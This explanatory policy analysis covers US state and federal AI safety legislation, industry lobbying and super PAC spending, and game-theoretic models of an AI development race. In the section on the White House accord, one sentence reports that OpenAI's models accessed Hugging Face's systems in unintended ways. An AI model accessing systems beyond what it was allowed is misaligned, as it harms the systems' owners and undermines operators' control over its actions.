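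Wiener's account of the bill had errors too. He wrote in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but according to the committee's June summary, the bill also allowed action over an imminent threat. He also wrote that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, but as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, the text required no connection with the state. The final version's definition of a developer still didn't mention one.

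### The August amendments and who still objected

The amendments answered many of the specific complaints, though some of them only in part.

| Objection | Text as passed | What critics could still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | No penalty of perjury | Existing law on false filings |
| Cost to start-ups | $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | The state could change the computing thresholds |
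| Impossible guarantees | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Responsibility for copies that others modify |
| Penalties before any harm | Civil penalties on developers only after harm or an imminent threat | What counts as imminent |
| A new bureaucracy | No Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board |
| Loss of trade secrets | Redactions, and an exemption from public-records requests | The auditor's access to unredacted material |

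Anthropic had earlier declined to support the bill as written and proposed changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. A company with sincere objections would probably respond this way after a legislature met half of them, but the letter is also consistent with self-interest, because the changes made the bill cheaper to comply with.

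OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies, that states would compete with them for scarce experts, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to a state running the safety plans and the new board but did not say that they would work badly.

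No amendment to SB 1047 could have satisfied Kwon, because he wanted a federal law, which only Congress can pass. The bill did defer to federal law wherever the two conflicted. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, they would back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to computing for research and fund AI education. None would have replaced the testing duties in SB 1047.

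Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm continued to oppose the bill after the amendments. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto and called the requirements premature in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

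Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might decide not to release models in California. In a second letter, on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the amendments but still saw serious problems with the bill. Lofgren's committee had helped write federal AI law, which gave her reasons of her own to prefer federal rules, so her agreement with OpenAI doesn't show that the company persuaded her.

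### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it well-intentioned but objected to the burden on California's leading AI companies (Michigan Public, 2024). According to The Hill, he also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments".

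These reasons are hard to reconcile with the start-up objection. Wiener had limited the bill to expensive models to spare small companies, but Newsom criticised it for leaving out small models. A bill that covered them would have regulated the start-ups that other critics wanted to protect.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models regardless of where people use them. He may have changed his mind about regulating models by size, since an expert group he had appointed recommended more transparency from frontier developers in June 2025. More probably, he had cared more about how much the earlier bill required of developers than about the size of the models it covered. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had wanted him to veto that bill, but he might have done so without hearing from either of them.

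### SB 53 and the companies that changed sides

SB 53, also by Wiener, kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the rules for operators of large computing clusters, and penalties tied to the cost of a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Legislators narrowed some of the bill's duties before passing it. At one stage, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, without requiring them to have that ability. It also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, which the signed law raised to $500 million. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

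Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill but later accepted it, and Meta called the signed law a positive step. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined the European Union's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request was milder than OpenAI's 2024 objection because it accepted a California law, provided that companies could satisfy it through other commitments. After the signing, Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the state was regulating how developers build models.

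### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, demanding documents or testimony as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. One of the groups was Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served a subpoena at his home in August. The legislature was considering SB 53 that month, and Encode was campaigning for it.

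Calvin said OpenAI asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, and for documents about SB 53. He believed the company was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them. He said Musk had not funded Encode.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. OpenAI wanted to know why it had done so and who was paying for it. Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation.

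Kwon's explanation accounts for a subpoena to Encode better than for the request about SB 53, which had no obvious connection with OpenAI's restructuring. But lawyers often ask for more than they need, and OpenAI may have wanted to find out whether Musk was funding a wider campaign against it. The known facts do not show that it meant to weaken support for the bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that saw what happened to Encode might keep quiet about the next bill, which would be a case of anticipated reaction.

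### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who later ran for Congress, sponsored the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted its text to be closer to SB 53. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
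| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes a safety plan and follows it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the financial regulator |

New York's original bill set penalties equal to those SB 1047 would have imposed on a $100 million model. Amendments cut them by 90% and removed the release ban, which had also been dropped in California. New York kept its short reporting deadline, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law while asking for a federal one. Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill.

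Hochul's changes went well beyond what was needed to address the objection about start-ups. A higher revenue threshold alone would have protected small companies, while lowering the penalties and removing the release ban helped the largest developers.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

OpenAI and Anthropic did not oppose Illinois's SB 315, which included the yearly outside audit that had been dropped from California's SB 53. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, which also included an audit. The audit was therefore probably not OpenAI's main reason for opposing SB 1047, unless its view of audits had changed by 2026.

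California's auditing laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as bills with different purposes. Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection in court if its model injured someone. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence.

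Support for a bill like the original SB 813 would be weak evidence that a company wants oversight, because the company might mainly want the protection from lawsuits. Developers' support for the original AB 1405 would be stronger evidence, because that bill offered them no such protection.

### Which objections ended

The table compares the companies' own positions and leaves out those of their trade associations. A dash means that a company's position is unknown.

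| Bill | Strongest duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Not releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Opposed | Wanted changes, then cautiously favourable | Raised concerns | Raised concerns | Opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publishing a safety plan and following it | Lobbied against; later listed it as supported | Supported | — | Lobbied against; later called it a positive step | Critical | Law |
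| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety plan, with incident reports in 72 hours | Welcomed the signed law | Welcomed the signed law | — | — | Opposed | Law, after amendment |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Yearly outside audit | Not among the opponents | Not among the opponents | — | — | — | Passed |

Anthropic wanted changes to SB 1047, became cautiously favourable when legislators made about half of them, and supported the lighter SB 53. This could mean that it sincerely objected to particular duties, or that it preferred whichever bill cost it less. SB 315 is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic did not fight the bill even though it added a costly duty.

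OpenAI's main objection in 2024 was that states should not regulate frontier safety at all. California never addressed that objection, yet OpenAI welcomed New York's law in 2025 and did not join the opposition to the Illinois audit. Either OpenAI held the objection less firmly than Kwon's letter suggested, or it had come to see state laws as a route to a federal one, as Lehane later described them.

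Andreessen Horowitz kept opposing these bills as the duties became lighter and the exemptions for small companies grew. After legislators removed the perjury penalty and the shutdown requirement, the firm relied on the broader argument that states should not regulate how companies develop models. It had already argued in an August 2024 letter that SB 1047 interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce and that laws should punish harmful conduct instead of regulating the technology. The firm probably held the broader objection from the start and first emphasized the threat of jail and the harm to start-ups because those arguments were more likely to persuade people.

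## The campaign to override state laws, and the election spending behind it

Opponents of the state bills had to fight each one separately, and by mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety laws anyway. A federal law with a preemption clause could override all three, along with any similar laws other states pass later. That would suit a company that wants no safety rules, and also one that accepts rules but would rather follow one set than fifty.

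A bill in Congress has to pass both houses and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent can therefore stop or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it.

However, the same obstacles protect state laws, which stay in force when Congress does nothing. A company that wants to override them needs Congress to pass a bill, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one.

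### From the budget bill to the courts

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have replaced most AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, but that vote overstates senators' opposition to preempting state laws, because Cruz voted with the majority. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, reports that by September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead". Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption.

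Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. That failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's Executive Order 14365 relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Commerce's evaluation had stalled by May, as had related work at two other agencies. The White House's March framework was four pages of recommendations to Congress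 and did not override any state laws.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's original law. Governor Jared Polis signed the lighter replacement before any court ruled, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but Colorado might have rewritten the law without any federal pressure. Polis had already expressed reservations about the original in his May 2024 signing statement, and business groups had been attacking its cost.

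### Bills that offered something in return

Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In their June 2026 draft, they offered binding safety duties in exchange for preemption, and later versions narrowed the preemption.

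| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Essentially none |
| Draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" how developers build models, for three years | Published risk plans, incident reports, outside audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Duties that rise with a developer's size |
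| Outline, November 2026 | Only weaker laws on those subjects | The same, with wider incident reporting and new audits |

The June draft's federal audits and transparency duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the preemption clause to get state laws struck down in court.

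Their worry was reasonable. Bullock points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have had no precedent for how broadly to read it. Trahan's own office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content, neither of which is a frontier safety law.

The sponsors then split the draft, partly because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause covers only subjects on which the Act imposes duties. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The Act would also restrict federal officials, who could halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency order.

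Obernolte told a conference in September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's November outline made that harder because Obernolte had not agreed to floor preemption. The new audits would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte. She would still need Republican votes, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes. Trump could also veto the bill.

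### Would one national standard be better?

Bullock works on catastrophic risks from AI, and he makes a strong case for federal rules. Illinois requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and withdraw licences. California's law has a similar weakness, since xAI complies with it by publishing a risk plan that Bullock considers cursory. He also argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem, only the federal government will have the staff and legal authority to deal with it, and that the government needs years to prepare.

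Industry groups emphasise consistency instead. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a December panel that states could adopt different definitions of AI products, and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. His example was children's online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do it, as Keith reports.

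That conflict is real, but the frontier safety laws do not seem to have one like it. Bullock describes the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, so a company that meets New York's deadline meets both. Small businesses are mostly exempt. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger for AI law in general than for the three laws that the FRONTIER Act targets.

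Bullock's argument is a reason for Congress to act, but not to override state laws. A federal agency could license auditors while the Illinois law stayed in force. Butler told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia, the legislator who wrote Utah's failed frontier bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states acted because Congress had not.

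The remaining argument for preemption, which Anthropic gave for its draft bill, is that some members of Congress may not vote for safety duties without preemption. Bullock would accept Congress replacing state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He thought the June draft's preemption went so far beyond this that passing it would do more harm than good.

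Floor preemption would give up much of the uniformity that companies want. It also leaves unclear which law is "more protective" when, for example, a state sets higher fines but requires fewer audits. None of the three panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 set no uniform rules or binding duties for companies. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the signers promised, among other things, to make sure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's models had done something very similar to Hugging Face in July. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A company that broke it would face no legal penalty, unlike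 a developer that broke the FRONTIER Act.

Trump treated the accord as a substitute for law. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reports that after meeting the executives that week, he said the industry should have no government guardrails and could police itself because "they love our country". The companies' intentions are less clear. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord for the company. If the signers cite the accord in 2027 as a reason not to pass the FRONTIER Act, they will be using it as a weaker substitute for the Act.

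Public Citizen calculated that executives at the meeting had given more than $220 million in total to Trump's super PAC and other projects associated with him. These gifts probably helped the executives get a hearing, but they are weaker evidence about where Trump's views came from, because he revoked Biden's safety order in January 2025, about eight months before Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to that super PAC.

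### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched Leading the Future, a network of several groups, in August 2025, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Its super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. One, American Mission, supports Republicans, and another arm supports Democrats, so the same donors can help candidates of both parties. The network also includes nonprofits, which generally don't have to name their donors. One of these, Build American AI, uses advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard.

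Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave the super PAC a combined $50 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total seems to include pledges, and the Brockmans never paid a second $25 million they had promised. The network spent at least $54 million on the elections.

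Brockman says his political donations serve OpenAI's mission, which he calls "bigger than companies", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI says the donations were personal. Both statements may be true, but Brockman also stands to gain from rules that let OpenAI release models sooner.

### Why the advertisements seldom mention AI

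The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in Texas ran advertisements that did not mention AI, including one for the Republican candidate Chris Gober. Fortune (2026) reported that the television spots and fliers the AI and cryptocurrency industries paid for in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to those industries.

The network campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. One advertisement attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that Lonsdale co-founded. US immigration authorities use Palantir's technology for deportations. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) reports that a former employee said viewers would not suspect who had paid for the advertisement.

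A super PAC trying to elect a candidate will talk about whatever wins votes, and light AI regulation probably doesn't. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites polls in which most voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits but ranked the subject far below other issues. The crypto industry used similar methods in 2024. Build American AI can discuss AI openly because it is campaigning for a law rather than a candidate.

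Most of the advertisements are about other subjects, so a victory for one of the network's candidates is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. But politicians know who paid for the advertisements, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a way of "sending a signal to other politicians".

### Public First, Guardrails Alliance and Meta

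Public First works much like its rival. A nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to affiliated super PACs, one of which supports Republicans. One affiliate received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The affiliate's filing would list the nonprofit as the source, but not necessarily the nonprofit's own donors.

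Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million by October 2026, twice its February pledge. That equals nearly two-thirds of the $63 million that Public First says it spent on the elections, although the nonprofit may have used some of Anthropic's money for other work. Public First therefore depends as much on one company's money as Leading the Future does on a few investors'.

Reuters describes Public First Action as opposed to federal preemption, whereas Anthropic's draft bill accepted preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard. Anthropic's money helps elect legislators who are likely to listen when Congress negotiates the details.

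Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, in June. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists union members and AI safety researchers among its backers. These backers have interests too, since unions want to protect jobs and safety researchers could gain work from testing requirements.

Meta gave $65 million to four super PACs of its own, focusing mainly on states that were considering AI laws or limits on data centers. The largest, the American Technology Excellence Project, received $45 million and returned $22 million in July and August. A group focused on California received $20 million and returned $3 million, after spending about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. The groups still kept about $40 million, and a state legislator may fear $1 million in spending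 more than a member of Congress would.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. It spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Several committees that favour safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. On 23 June 2026, Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39% to 35%.

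The Leading the Future network helped to defeat Bores, a sponsor of safety laws, but the winner, Lasher, does not oppose such laws either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on data centers, and promised after winning to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores.

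It is also unclear how much the network contributed to the defeat. Lasher was the favourite and benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks created a backlash that helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. But his supporters' $19 million could also explain his rise. Early polls do not settle the question because they conflict. In March, Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's put him third with 11%, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports.

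### Brockman and Conway withdraw

After the New York race, OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's donation. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) relays a Semafor report on leaked internal messages, in which staff warned that the donation was hurting OpenAI's reputation and might drive researchers to Anthropic. In September Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more.

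In mid-October Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, also distanced himself from it. His spokesperson said he would not donate again, and Conway started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

Neither man said he had changed his mind about regulation. Their withdrawals show that supporting Leading the Future had become damaging for people who needed the goodwill of AI researchers or Democrats. Andreessen Horowitz depends less on either group, which may explain why it remained the network's main funder.

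### What the November results show

In a count soon after the election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed (85%) had won, with two races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 that Public First backed (59%) had won. These rates make Leading the Future look much more effective.

Most of this difference could come from the choice of candidates. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 victories even if its money changes nothing. By late September the two networks had spent a combined $52.6 million on safe seats, and their candidates almost always won, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Common Dreams. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that pro-Israel groups also had a high win rate in November, with victories for 169 of 185 tracked candidates, but lost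 some of their most expensive contests.

Spending on a safe seat can still affect a close primary, and it can buy access to someone who will probably stay in Congress for years. The win rate doesn't measure either effect.

The races below are more informative, since most of them were in doubt or involved a candidate with a clear record on AI.

| Candidate | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
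| Alex Bores (D), US House, New York | About $8 million against, $19 million for | Lost primary |
| Darline Graham (R), US Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future: over $4.1 million for | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), US House, North Carolina | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R), US House, Montana | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
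| Jimmy Gomez (D), US House, California | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost |
| Scott Wiener (D), US House, California | Public First: for | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D), US House, Colorado | Public First: for | Won |
| Byron Donalds (R), governor, Florida | Leading the Future: over $2 million for; Public First: advertisements for | Won |

Most of the candidates that Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Graham, Buckhout and Flint were Republicans in a year when Democrats won heavily, so their losses don't show that voters punished them for taking AI money. Similarly, Wiener and Rutinel won as Democrats in a good year for their party. Their victories matter more for what Congress does next, because both wrote major state AI laws.

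Electing a candidate may not produce the policy a donor wants. Donalds won, but after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, now calls for "federal guardrails". The network also backed Obernolte in his June primary, days before he released a draft that would require audits.

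### Did the spending frighten legislators?

Leading the Future could lose most close races and still succeed if legislators dropped safety bills to avoid becoming its next target. When it singled out Bores, it promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians "in states across the country" who stood in the way of its AI agenda.

The best evidence would come from comparing state legislators who planned to run for Congress, and so had more to fear from the network, with those who had no such plans. Suppose 10% of those planning to run sponsored a frontier safety bill in the year before the announcement, and 6% in the year after. If the figure for the other legislators stayed at 8%, fear of the network would be a plausible explanation. If it also fell by four points, a cause affecting both groups, such as White House opposition, would be more likely. Bill sponsorship is public, so researchers could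 make this comparison, although they would have to judge who was planning to run.

A draft bill that its sponsor abandoned soon after the announcement would also be useful evidence, especially if an aide's message mentioned the super PAC. A later recollection would be weaker evidence, because blaming a powerful enemy is more flattering than admitting that a bill had no support.

The public record suggests that the election spending has not silenced legislators in general. The 203 state lawmakers signed their letter a week before the Bores primary, while Leading the Future was still spending against him, though signing with 202 others is much safer than sponsoring a bill alone. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which now has more than two dozen members. But legislators who kept quiet out of fear would not appear in either group, so these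 examples cannot show how many did.

Fiefia faced a different threat, a White House letter opposing his Utah safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate, and the letter may have done more to stop it than any advertisement. Despite defying the White House, Fiefia, who criticised AI super PACs during his campaign, beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. He plans to bring the bill back.

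The threat from Leading the Future probably weakened after June. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores, and Public First had shown that it would spend heavily to defend a candidate. If fear of such attacks had been keeping many legislators from sponsoring safety bills, more should sponsor them in 2027, particularly those planning to run for Congress. But legislators might also sponsor bills in the hope of receiving Public First's money, so an increase would not be clear evidence that fear had held them back.

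## Rivalry between states, and competitiveness as a reason to hold back

People who want to override state AI laws often say that such laws help China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). European governments make a similar argument about falling behind the United States.

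Some opponents of AI safety regulation argue that a country's rules slow its own developers while foreign developers carry on. They expect whoever builds the most capable AI first to gain a lasting military or economic advantage. If that is a hostile government, they argue, everyone else ends up less safe than if the cautious country had taken some risks and stayed ahead.

The competitiveness argument is much stronger against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act than against California's SB 53, because a pause on advanced development would slow an American developer, while publishing a risk plan hardly would. The argument also assumes that a lead lasts. Reaching a breakthrough a few weeks earlier is worth much less if rivals can copy it within months.

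### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their developers or to race. The tables below use invented numbers, and each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

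If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, even though both would prefer the 6 they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

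If racing, even by one country, brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, every expected payoff halves except the one for mutual restraint. The result is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a restrained China now brings the United States only 5, so it has no reason to break an agreement that China is keeping. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence, whereas in the first game, confidence that China will hold back only makes racing more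 tempting.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 40%. But leaders act on the risk they perceive, so a president who puts it at 5% will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma even if the true figure is 50%. An agreement fails if only one government sees the danger. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries that deal with each other for years might sustain restraint by threatening to resume racing if the other side cheats.

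### How more information can raise the risk

In the tables, each country either races or doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can choose any level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

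A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a politician who says a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe is claiming that e is close to 1. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

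se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
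| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to do the same to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

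The information in the model is about capability, and no team can check another's precautions or make an agreement, so the result doesn't mean that inspections are dangerous. An inspector who confirms that a rival ran its safety tests provides different information from a spy who reports that the rival is three months behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and making agreements to avoid the outcome the race would otherwise produce.

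In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a simpler race, repeatedly choosing safe or unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. They chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned comparison showed no effect, so the findings need to be replicated.

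If governments behave the same way, the experiment somewhat supports the claim that a country with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. It also implies that keeping China behind could make Chinese developers less careful. But governments, unlike the experiment's participants, have advisers, elections and armies.

### Paris, New Delhi and the missing British bill

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused and gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Britain's government said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't do enough on national security.

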